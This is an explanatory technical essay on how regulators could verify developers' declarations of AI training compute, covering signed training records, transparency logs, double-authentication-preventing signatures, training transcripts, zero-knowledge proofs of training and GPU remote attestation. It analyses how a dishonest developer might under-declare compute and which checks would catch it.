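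Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that acts as this observer. It works in four steps:

1. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and the training settings through a locked-down interface, which does not let it run its own code on the platform.
2. A worker machine trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings, the software environment and the resources used.
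3. The worker hashes the inputs and outputs and lists them in a signed in-toto record.
4. It writes a bill of materials that refers to this record, signs it with the platform's key, and stores everything where the developer cannot alter it.

AIBoMGen, rather than the developer, writes the claim about how a model was trained. It does not calculate training compute, but it records the dataset and the number of passes over it. A similar platform for language models could use those records to work out the number of training tokens, so a developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens there could not declare 10 trillion.

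The platform also makes it harder for a developer to split a run into two declarations, because the platform itself hashes the starting model. The record for the second half would list the halfway weights as an input, with the same hash as the output of the first half. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the automatic linking of records to future work. Even with automatic linking, the developer could download the halfway weights, change one number and upload them again, and the hashes would no longer match. To prevent this, the platform could generate the starting weights for any run that the developer presents as new.

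Producing the record took little time in the tests, which used a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Training for five passes over the data took 13.1 seconds on average, and producing the record took another 0.39 seconds. With 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and the record took 0.38 seconds. But the tests varied only the number of passes, and larger files take longer to hash. If the Site A dataset filled 40 terabytes, hashing it at one gigabyte per second would take 11 hours, which is under 2% of a 30-day run, and several machines could share the work.

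The evidence for security is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues state in the abstract that evaluations show the platform "reliably detects unauthorized modifications", but the paper supports this with a written threat analysis and no count of attacks tried or caught. The claim is plausible for finished files, since any change to a file changes its hash. An attacker who breaks out of the container, finds a flaw in the interface or steals the signing key is a more serious threat, and they acknowledge all three possibilities. The platform also accepts poisoned data if the files are in a valid format.

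Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AIBoMGen as a proof of concept that is not ready for production. It runs only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows, for classification and regression on images and tables, but developers of large language models normally write their own training code. If the developer ran the platform in its own data centre, the record would again be self-reported. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. They also suggest that each approved organisation could later hold its own signing key. That would be a mistake for compute declarations, because a developer with such a key could sign records of jobs that the platform never ran.

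Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, and Millet, of the company Mithril Security, describe a prototype called AICert that bases a similar record on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a hardware security component found on most server motherboards. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and system files, so a verifier can tell whether anyone has altered them. AICert then links the training code, data and amount of compute to the hash of the resulting weights.

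Aguirre and Millet argue that this removes the need for a trusted third party. But their prototype runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses a virtual TPM, which Microsoft supplies in software, so the verifier still has to trust Microsoft. In July 2024, AICert supported only fine-tuning existing models on publicly available data, and no outside auditor had examined it.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each output of the finished model. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, and it has no standing as a standard. Its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. Its sample records include the dataset's token count and the model's parameter count, but not the number of passes over the data, so a reader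 could not calculate the training compute from them.

### How a public log works

None of these signatures shows what else the signer has signed. The developer could send the Commission a declaration of 4.2×10^24 FLOP for Site A and send investors one of 1.26×10^25 FLOP for the same site and month, and both signatures would verify. Signing conflicting statements and showing them to different people is called equivocation.

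A transparency log makes equivocation visible by putting all signed statements in one public list that can only grow. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the mechanism could log any kind of data. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (IETF, March 2026), sets out a general design for logging signed statements.

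The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. With seven entries, whose hashes are h1 to h7, the tree looks like this:

```
                root
              /      \
         h1234        h567
         /   \        /   \
      h12     h34   h56    h7
      / \     / \   / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4 h5  h6
```

The log's operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary, called a tree head, commits the operator to all the entries and their order.

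An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the Site A declaration is the fourth entry. The verifier hashes it to get h4, and the operator supplies h3, h12 and h567. The verifier combines h3 and h4 into h34, then h12 and h34 into h1234, and finally h1234 and h567 into the root. If the result matches the signed root, the declaration is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows. With a million entries, it needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

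A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the verifier kept the root from when the log had three entries, the hash of h12 and h3. The operator supplies h12, h3, h4 and h567. The verifier recomputes the old root from the first two values and the new root from all four. Since h12 and h3 go into both calculations, the first three entries cannot have changed.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one showing the Commission the lower figure and the other showing the investors the higher one. Each log would pass both tests. Laurie and colleagues concede that clients have to trust the log unless they compare the tree heads they receive, and they leave open how clients should do this. If two clients hold tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signatures on them prove that it kept two logs.

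The design in IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, brings in outside parties called cosigners. They check that the log is behaving correctly and add their own signatures to it, and some may keep full copies. (They are often called witnesses, but have nothing to do with the witness in a zero-knowledge proof.)

An honest cosigner won't approve conflicting versions of the log, so the number of signatures verifiers require determines how many cosigners must be dishonest for an operator to get two versions accepted. Suppose there are five cosigners and verifiers require four signatures on every tree head. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so an operator with two versions would need at least three dishonest cosigners. If verifiers required only three signatures, two groups might share just one member, and one dishonest cosigner would be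 enough.

### What a log settles

A log helps only if verifiers reject declarations that are not in it. The developer then has to log both of its conflicting declarations for Site A, and anyone who reads the log can find them. If the developer logs only a cryptographic commitment to each declaration to keep the contents confidential, the two entries look unrelated. For readers to find the conflict, the developer would have to leave the site and month readable and hide only the figures.

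Logging also limits backdating. The developer can write any date into a declaration, but it cannot add a declaration first written in December to a tree whose root the operator signed in June. The log does not show how long a declaration existed before the developer submitted it.

The log can also reveal that someone has stolen a key. A thief who signs in the developer's name must log the declaration before anyone will accept it, and the developer can watch for declarations it never made. Laurie and colleagues stress that logs do not detect misuse themselves, so someone has to watch them. In their protocol, the operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed maximum delay. They calculate that a fraudulent certificate could be in use for up to twice that delay before anyone could inspect it.

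A log's operator can screen submissions. In the log service that Microsoft describes, registration policies restrict which issuers may submit statements and in what format. A regulator's log could likewise reject declarations with inconsistent arithmetic.

But a log accepts false declarations if they are consistent, and it does not reveal runs that nobody logged. Website owners need logged certificates because browsers can refuse unlogged ones, but a model works whether or not it is logged. CoSAI suggests that organisations use signed claims to decide which models may run on their infrastructure, and cloud companies could refuse models without a logged record. This would put pressure on developers that sell through those companies, but would not affect a model that a developer uses only in its own data centre. Finding undeclared runs requires counting the chips and the hours they were used.

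### Signatures that expose a double signer

A log reveals equivocation, but others must punish it. *Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2015) describes a scheme, first published in 2014, that makes the punishment automatic. The signer splits every statement into a subject and a message. If it signs two different messages on the same subject, anyone who sees both signatures can compute its signing key.

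They had in mind governments that order a certificate authority to issue a second, fraudulent certificate for a website. The authority could object that complying would expose its signing key. The target of the surveillance could also use the exposed key to issue certificates.

The signing key in their construction consists of two large primes, and the verification key includes their product n. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate square roots modulo n, which are numbers whose squares leave a given remainder when divided by n. If we ignore signs, each suitable number has two different roots, and anyone who knows both can find the primes. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, the number 4 has the roots 2 and 9, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4. The difference between these roots, 9 − 2 = 7, is one of the primes. In general, for roots x and y, the greatest common divisor of x − y and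 n is one of the primes.

To sign a statement, the signer derives 160 numbers from the subject and hashes the subject and message together into 160 bits. Each bit determines which root of the corresponding number goes into the signature. A second message on the same subject gives the same 160 numbers but different bits, so the two signatures contain different roots of at least one number. Those two roots are enough to find the primes.

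With 2048-bit keys, a signature is 40 kilobytes, and Poettering and Stebila's implementation took 1.5 seconds to sign and 0.3 seconds to verify. This would be acceptable for monthly declarations. Later work, including *Short Double- and N-Times-Authentication-Preventing Signatures from ECDSA and More*, builds such schemes from ECDSA signatures. The proof that the key leaks assumes that the signer generated the key correctly. A regulator dealing with a possibly dishonest developer should therefore require a zero-knowledge proof that the key has the right form before certifying it.

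For Site A, the subject could be "Site A, June 2026" and the message could be everything else in the declaration. Signing both 4.2×10^24 and 1.26×10^25 FLOP would then expose the developer's key. The regulator would have to fix the reporting periods, though. If the developer could choose its own dates, it could sign one figure for 1 to 30 June and another for 2 June to 1 July without repeating a subject. The developer could also avoid exposure by signing the second figure with a different certified key, perhaps a subsidiary's, because a key is exposed only if it signs both figures.

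Under this scheme, an honest developer who signed a correction would destroy its key. Poettering and Stebila suggest adding a counter to the subject when an authority has to reissue a certificate. The developer could then safely sign "Site A, June 2026, version 2", but it could also show version 1 to the Commission and version 2 to investors. A log would still be needed so that both could find the latest version.

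With ordinary signatures, two conflicting declarations already prove that the developer contradicted itself. Poettering and Stebila object that the consequences vary too much. After security failures at two certificate authorities in 2011, Comodo revoked the extra certificates and got some bad publicity, while DigiNotar went bankrupt. For compute declarations, however, a regulator can set the penalty in advance. Exposing the key also lets the developer dismiss its older declarations as forgeries, unless a log shows that they predate the exposure. For most developers, ordinary signatures and a log therefore seem better. The stronger scheme might suit a cloud provider that fears a government will order it to sign a second, false set of usage records.

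### Expired and revoked keys

An honest signer can still lose control of a key. *Practical Signing Right Revocation* lists hacking, lost hardware and accidents as causes, and notes that organisations also need to withdraw signing rights when employees leave. The authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, or confirm on request that a given certificate is still good. Revocation matters less for certificates that last only minutes, because they expire before a thief can do much with them.

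Short-lived certificates need a log if people will consult the declarations years later. The certificate behind the Site A signature was valid for only a few minutes, so by December it would have expired long ago. The verifier would need evidence that the developer signed while it was valid, which a log entry from those minutes provides.

The log also limits the damage if a signing key is stolen. Suppose the developer signs and logs the June declaration on 2 July, a thief copies the key on 10 July, and the developer notices on 20 July. Everything logged before the 10th can still be trusted, and the developer can identify any later declarations that it did not make. Without a log, the thief could backdate forgeries, and verifiers would have to doubt every signature made with the key. Under Sharif's proposal, recipients must reject all model outputs signed with a compromised key. This makes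 sense for outputs that recipients check within minutes, but applying the same rule to compute declarations would needlessly invalidate old ones.

The developer usually supplies the date of the theft, and might invent one to disown an awkward declaration. The regulator could treat every logged declaration as binding unless the developer disputes it within, say, two weeks. That seems fair, because the developer can easily watch the log for its own name.

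A stolen key would be especially damaging to AIBoMGen, because a single key signs every developer's records. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in secure hardware and replacing it regularly. They also propose adopting Sigstore and its log, Rekor, which would let verifiers continue to accept records signed before a theft.

A regulator might also revoke a developer's certificate for lying. Verifiers would then reject the developer's new declarations, but the signatures on its earlier ones would remain genuine. The regulator would have to investigate separately which of those declarations were true.

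## Training transcripts and zero-knowledge proofs of training

An investigator who doubts an old declaration could ask the developer for a training transcript, a detailed record of the run, and use it to repeat part of the run. The transcript contains checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals), the order in which the model saw the data, and the random seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices). A transcript is harder to invent than a log of token counts, because training from each checkpoint on the listed data must produce the next one.

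### Re-running part of a run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer hands over each checkpoint with a list of the data that led to it and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint, rejecting the transcript if the two differ too much. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole run, so the verifier checks only some.

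The Site A run took 2.5 million steps of 4 million tokens each. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides it into 2,500 intervals, each of which took the cluster about 17 minutes. An inspector with 64 similar chips could repeat one interval in about 18 hours. Storing the checkpoints is a bigger burden, because together they would take up about 1.75 petabytes. In each checkpoint, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, and a common optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which adds 560 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

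Random checks work well against a transcript with many false intervals. If 10% are false, 30 checks miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But suppose a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens and deletes 5,000 consecutive checkpoints from the middle of the transcript. The remaining transcript looks like a run of 10 trillion tokens, and only the interval that spans the cut fails to reproduce. Thirty random checks would have a 1.2% chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore also check the intervals in which the weights moved furthest, because the change in weights across the cut comes from about 5 million steps of training.

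The developer could avoid that check by deleting the beginning of the transcript instead. It would present the weights after 5 million steps as the random initial weights, and every remaining interval would reproduce correctly.

### Forged transcripts

After Jia and colleagues published their scheme, other researchers forged transcripts that passed some of its checks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, building on an earlier proposal by Shavit. They define a "proof-of-training-data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights.

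One method requires the developer to commit to the random seed before training. If the seed determines the starting weights, the verifier can recompute them, so the developer cannot pass off half-trained weights as random numbers. This would also expose a split run, in which the developer declares the second half of a run as a separate one. A policy-based signature could not catch this.

Another method works because a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than others. The verifier measures a checkpoint's error on the data that the transcript lists immediately before that checkpoint. If the error is no lower than on similar text the model has not seen, the developer probably did not train on that data at that point.

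Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from the proof-of-learning literature. This is weaker evidence of security than digital signatures have, because the definition of a secure signature scheme covers every feasible attack, including those researchers haven't thought of.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists two practical limits. The developer must disclose its training data, weights and code to the verifier, and the protocol does not work when the data are not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data as it learns. A transcript of this kind could therefore cover the June run at Site A but not any reinforcement learning that follows, whose compute the European Commission also counts.

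### Why an honest re-run gives different weights

Rerunning the training described in a transcript rarely gives exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

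*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) adds that results can vary with the type of hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so a verifier has no unique sequence of values to check against. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

The verifier therefore has to accept checkpoints that match only approximately. If the tolerance is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, forgers can alter the weights a little in every interval. Shorter intervals allow a smaller tolerance but require more checkpoints.

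Alternatively, the developer can force the hardware to perform its operations in a fixed order. Several parties can then run the same computation and call in a referee if their results differ. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that this works as long as one of the parties is honest, but that an outsider cannot verify the result alone. For Site A, this approach would also mean paying for at least one more 30-day run on 4,096 chips.

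### The relation between data and weights

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer keeps the transcript secret and proves that it is correct. Melissaris and colleagues define such proofs for XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, but the definition has the same form for a neural network. Let X be the dataset and W the weights. The developer publishes two commitments, c_X and c_W, and proves that it knows X, W and two random strings r and s for which

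c_X = Com(X; r),  c_W = Com(W; s)  and  W = Train(X).

Com is the algorithm that makes commitments. Train is a public program that fixes everything else about the run, including the model's architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the seed.

Soundness means that a developer has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier unless it actually knows a suitable X and W.

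The equation W = Train(X) makes sense only if Train always gives the same answer for the same X. Designers therefore replace ordinary floating-point numbers with fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With four decimal places, for example, the computer stores 0.5 as 5,000. Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point version of XGBoost came within 1% of the standard version's accuracy.

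Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, note that existing proofs check this rounded computation and establish nothing directly about the exact result. They construct what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier compute approximately. As with transcripts, every check must tolerate a small error, which a dishonest prover can exploit each time. In their main theorem, the number of digits that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive operations. The Site A run has at least 2.5 million consecutive steps, so applying the theorem to the whole run would require impractically long numbers. For now, a developer that wants to prove its training has to train using arithmetic that suits the proof.

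### One gradient step as equations

The systems used to prove claims about training do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach the prime. Real systems often use primes about 77 digits long, but the prime 101 is enough for an example.

Consider a model with a single weight w, which predicts the value w × x for an input x. The current weight is 3, and the training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 11. With a learning rate of 1/8, one step of training consists of four equations:

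1. The prediction is y = w × x = 6.
2. The error is e = y − 11 = −5.
3. The gradient, which shows how the error changes with the weight, is g = e × x = −10.
4. The new weight w′ satisfies 8w′ + ρ = 8w − g = 34, where the remainder ρ is between 0 and 7.

The solution is w′ = 4 with a remainder of 2 (the exact answer would be 4.25). The developer commits to the old weight, the new weight and the training example, then proves that it knows values of y, e, g and ρ that satisfy all four equations.

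Without the limit on the remainder, the developer could choose any new weight and let ρ make up the difference. The proof must also show that the new weight lies within a plausible range, say −20 to 20. Otherwise, the developer could claim that w′ = 80. Then 8w′ = 640, which is 6 × 101 + 34 and therefore counts as 34, so the false weight satisfies the equation with a remainder of zero. Melissaris and colleagues warn that dishonest developers can exploit such overflows, and they report that earlier proofs of training and inference (running a finished model) had gaps in their soundness.

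A language model needs billions of such equations for each step, most of them for multiplying matrices. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and provers can use a method called sumcheck to prove the total of a very large sum. For a sum of about a million terms, sumcheck takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short polynomial. A prover who started with a false total almost certainly gets caught. The verifier does little work, but the prover still has to go through all the terms.

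Some operations, such as exponentials and square roots, are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. For these, the designers publish a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

### How recursion joins the steps

Valid proofs of individual steps don't prove a whole training run, because the developer could leave steps out or reorder them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a chain of hashes. Each step's proof includes a hash of the model's state before the step and a hash of its state after, and the second hash must equal the first hash in the next step's proof.

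They then use recursion, in which a proof shows that other proofs are valid. The developer takes the proofs of two consecutive steps and produces one new proof that both are correct and that their hashes connect. It does the same with the next two steps, then merges the merged proofs, and so on. After 14 rounds, 10,000 step proofs become one. The 2.5 million steps at Site A would need 22 rounds. The final proof connects the starting model to the finished one, and verifying it takes about as long for a long run as for a short one.

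Before training starts, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting model and the training program. The program can select the examples for each step with a public seed, so that anyone can repeat the selection. If the selection must stay secret, the developer can instead prove that every example belongs to the committed dataset. In some tests, Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate and one of the optimiser's constants, and the proofs failed immediately.

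### Costs and model sizes

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves complete training steps for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds, almost 15 minutes, to prove one step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of training VGG-11 for 150 passes over its data would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years.

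Later systems reduced the work by proving only fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix contains about 67 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adds the product of two narrow matrices, which together contain only 131,072 numbers.

Akgül and colleagues prove rank-8 LoRA steps in 16.8 seconds each on a server with several high-end graphics processors. The final proof for a run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop verifies it in 0.18 seconds. The fixed-point arithmetic made the fine-tuned models only slightly worse, raising their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

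These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the language model or give its size. It also reports merging 10,000 step proofs per pass over the data, although its larger dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would take only about 3,100 steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, is a better guide to the time and memory that proofs for large models require. Xia and colleagues ran its software themselves and needed 327 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens. The proof did not fit on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so they used one with 80.

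The proof in *zkLLMPoT* covers a property of the finished weights and none of the training steps, although the paper's title includes "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses some test sequences, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those sequences. Liang and colleagues state that the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, which is why the computation it requires does not depend on the length of the training run.

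| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | Unnamed language model, LoRA rank 8 | A fine-tuning run | 16.8 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Four language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One test of the finished weights | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB | under 0.5 s |

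Liang and colleagues present their system as more efficient than Kaizen, but the two systems prove different things. They calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of individual operations on artificial numbers. Their figure of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters also relies partly on interpolation.

A test of the finished weights could still give an auditor indirect evidence about compute. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens should predict text better than the same model trained on 10 trillion, so a surprisingly good result would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove that the developer used more compute, since better data can have the same effect.

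The Site A model, with 70 billion parameters, is more than five times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model in Xia and colleagues' *VeriLoRA* test, and about 7,000 times the size of Kaizen's. (Xia and colleagues also list a model with 31 billion parameters, but that proof covers inference, and the figure comes from a vendor's blog post.)

The number of steps is an even bigger obstacle. If the computation needed for a *VeriLoRA* proof grew in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens, proving the 30-day Site A run would take about 67 years on 4,096 graphics processors of the kind *VeriLoRA* used. This is probably an underestimate, because pre-training updates the whole model, while LoRA updates only a small part of it.

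A more realistic approach would combine proofs with transcripts. The developer would commit to the state of the model after every step, and the verifier would then choose 300 steps at random for the developer to prove. By the same estimate, proving them would take about three days on 4,096 processors. If 1% of the steps were false, the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting the fraud.

A transcript with one large cut would still almost always pass. To prevent this, the developer could also prove that the weights changed by no more than a fixed limit at every step. A developer hiding a large cut would then have to spread it over many false steps, and a random sample would be more likely to include one of them.

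### What the proof establishes about compute

If the developer attached a full proof to its declaration, anyone could calculate the compute figure from the public training program. The program specifies the number of parameters (P), the number of steps and the number of tokens per step, and the last two multiply to give the total number of training tokens (D). The compute is then 6 × P × D = 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The proof would tie this figure to the weights by showing that the program, run on the committed data, produces exactly the committed weights.

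This would prevent the simplest lie described in the earlier sections. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens could not declare 10 trillion, because it would need a 10-trillion-token training run that ended in the same weights. The program would also show how many times the model passed over the data, so nobody could mistake 164 passes over a small dataset for one pass over a large one.

The proof would not establish the site or the month, since the equations hold wherever and whenever the developer did the calculation. A proof of fine-tuning also leaves out the original training, which used most of the compute. Akgül and colleagues start from a published model and prove only what happened afterwards. If they had fine-tuned the Site A model on their 200,000 examples, each padded to 2,048 tokens, the proof would have covered about 1.7×10^20 FLOP, or 0.004% of the compute used to train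 the original model.

More importantly, a proof of training gives roughly a lower bound on the compute the developer used. To prove every step, the developer must know all the intermediate values, and it has to compute them unless it can use a shortcut such as repeating the same calculation. But a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs an upper bound, and no proof about one run can show that the developer did not carry out others. The failed run in May used 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and the proof for June would be valid whether or not that run had happened.

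### Data that the developer chooses

A developer could use such a hidden run to improve a model whose training it can prove. Suppose it secretly trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.26×10^25 FLOP. It then uses this model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes another 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and trains the declared model on that text. The proof for the declared model is valid, and its compute figure of 4.2×10^24 FLOP is correct for that run, but the developer has used 1.82×10^25 FLOP in total. Under the Commission's rules, the declaration should also include the compute used to generate the text if the developer keeps the text private.

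The proof cannot expose this because the commitment only fixes the dataset's contents. Tan and colleagues explicitly place attacks with a freely chosen or forged dataset outside their threat model, which they describe as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. They assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, so the developer cannot "arbitrarily craft, replace, or modify" it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that trains on certified patient records. But the developer of a general-purpose language model normally assembles its own dataset, so the excluded case is the usual one for declarations of compute.

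Labelling the data does not solve the problem, because the labels can be false. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, every example carries a record of its source, licence and category, and the developer can prove that it respected a limit on each category, such as the 5% cap on medical texts in one simulation. They claim that violations are "cryptographically impossible to hide", but this is true only of violations that appear in the labels. A developer that labels a medical text as general, or machine-written text as human-written, can still produce a valid proof.

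Tan and colleagues suggest that trusted sources or further proofs could establish where the data came from. For instance, a publisher could sign its articles, and the developer could prove that every example in the dataset carries a publisher's signature. Other tools can prove that a text came from a particular website. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, caution that such tools establish only the source of the data, not whether the data are correct. The tools also don't establish who or what wrote the text. A developer could publish its older model's output on its own website, download it, and truthfully prove that the text came from the web.

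## Statements signed by the chip: remote attestation of AI hardware

A proof of training shows that a calculation is correct, but not which machines did it or when. A chip that signed reports on its own work could supply that evidence. The chip would then be the authorised signer, usually certified by its manufacturer. Cloud customers already use a technique of this kind, called remote attestation, to check a rented machine before they send it confidential data.

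### How a device signs a report

IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), a draft of the standard architecture for attestation, starts from a "root of trust". This is a component that gives the device an identity and protects the measurements it makes of its own software. On a GPU such as the NVIDIA H100, the process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching verification key belongs to a genuine H100.
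2. At start-up, the chip refuses any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It also hashes the firmware and its settings, and these hashes are the measurements.
3. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a nonce, a random number for one use only.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
5. The recipient checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with published values for approved firmware.

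The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, the developer could save a report, replace the firmware, and present the old report as if it described the altered chip.

The standard architecture has three roles, which also appear in IETF's *Evidence Encoding for HSMs* (2026). An attester sends evidence about itself to a verifier, which checks it for a relying party. At Site A, the attesters would be the GPUs and the computers that host them, and the relying party would be the European Commission. The verifier could be a specialist service that keeps track of approved firmware, so that the Commission would not have to. But if NVIDIA ran that service as well as issuing the certificates, the Commission would depend on it for both.

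A GPU takes its instructions from a program on the host's main processor, the CPU, so the verifier needs to know what that program is. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the verifier check. Intel's version, TDX, runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host's owner cannot read or alter. The CPU signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded there. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU.

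The program can then sign its own statements. It generates a key pair inside the TEE, and the CPU includes a hash of the public key in the attestation report. Anyone who checks the report learns that a program with a known hash, running on a genuine processor, holds the signing key.

A hash taken at launch does not show what happened afterwards. If the program has a flaw, an intruder could take control of it without changing the hash. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, therefore treats the state of the running system as a separate layer of evidence, alongside the platform and the software image.

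### What a GPU report contains

According to Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, NVIDIA's attestation rests on a device identity fused into the hardware and signed measurements of firmware and configuration. A draft at the IETF on devices attached to a TEE asks for the same evidence. With the nonce and the signature, this gives the following contents:

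- the identity of the chip, backed by the manufacturer's certificate
- measurements of the firmware
- measurements of the configuration, such as whether confidential mode is on
- the verifier's nonce
- the chip's signature on all of this

None of these descriptions mentions a count of operations. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari notes that they were built for debugging and that firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari also finds no working prototype of a tamper-resistant compute meter, so today's reports are very unlikely to include a trustworthy count. Site A's 4,096 chips could produce the same reports in June whether they trained a model all month or sat idle.

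Confidential mode makes the existing counters harder to use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the mode switches off detailed profiling of the GPU's work, because precise timings could leak protected data. A monthly total would leak far less, but the manufacturer would have to provide a protected way to report it.

Ansari compares three designs for a meter. Designers could scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each circuit physically exposed. They could instead pass all the chip's traffic through a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third option, adapting the existing counters, would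 be the cheapest but also the weakest. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

In the meantime, software in a TEE could do the counting. The regulator would inspect the source code of a training program and record its hash. The program would count tokens as it processed them, calculate 6 × P × D, and sign the result. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens could no longer delete two thirds of the log before signing, as it could with a functional signature. The program would also have to generate the starting weights itself, as a platform such as AIBoMGen would.

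### Evidence of a chip's location

The Site A declaration names a place, which attestation reports usually omit. Many rented GPUs offer no attestation. Alpay and Alpay address both problems with a program that any customer can run on a rented GPU.

The program times memory accesses from each of the GPU's processing units and uses the pattern of delays as a fingerprint of the chip. During six hours at full load, the fingerprint varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles. It separated two chips perfectly, but these were different models, so the test does not show that the fingerprint can tell one H100 from another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

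To locate the chip, they measure how long a message takes to reach it and return. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of t seconds limits the distance d in kilometres to

d ≤ ½ × t × 200,000.

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres of the measuring point. Using 168 measuring points around the world, Alpay and Alpay located an NVIDIA B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

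The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a short round trip is good evidence that something near Site A answered. A long round trip does not prove that the chip is far away. The fingerprint is meant to stop the owner from using a different chip near Site A to answer.

### From one GPU to a cluster

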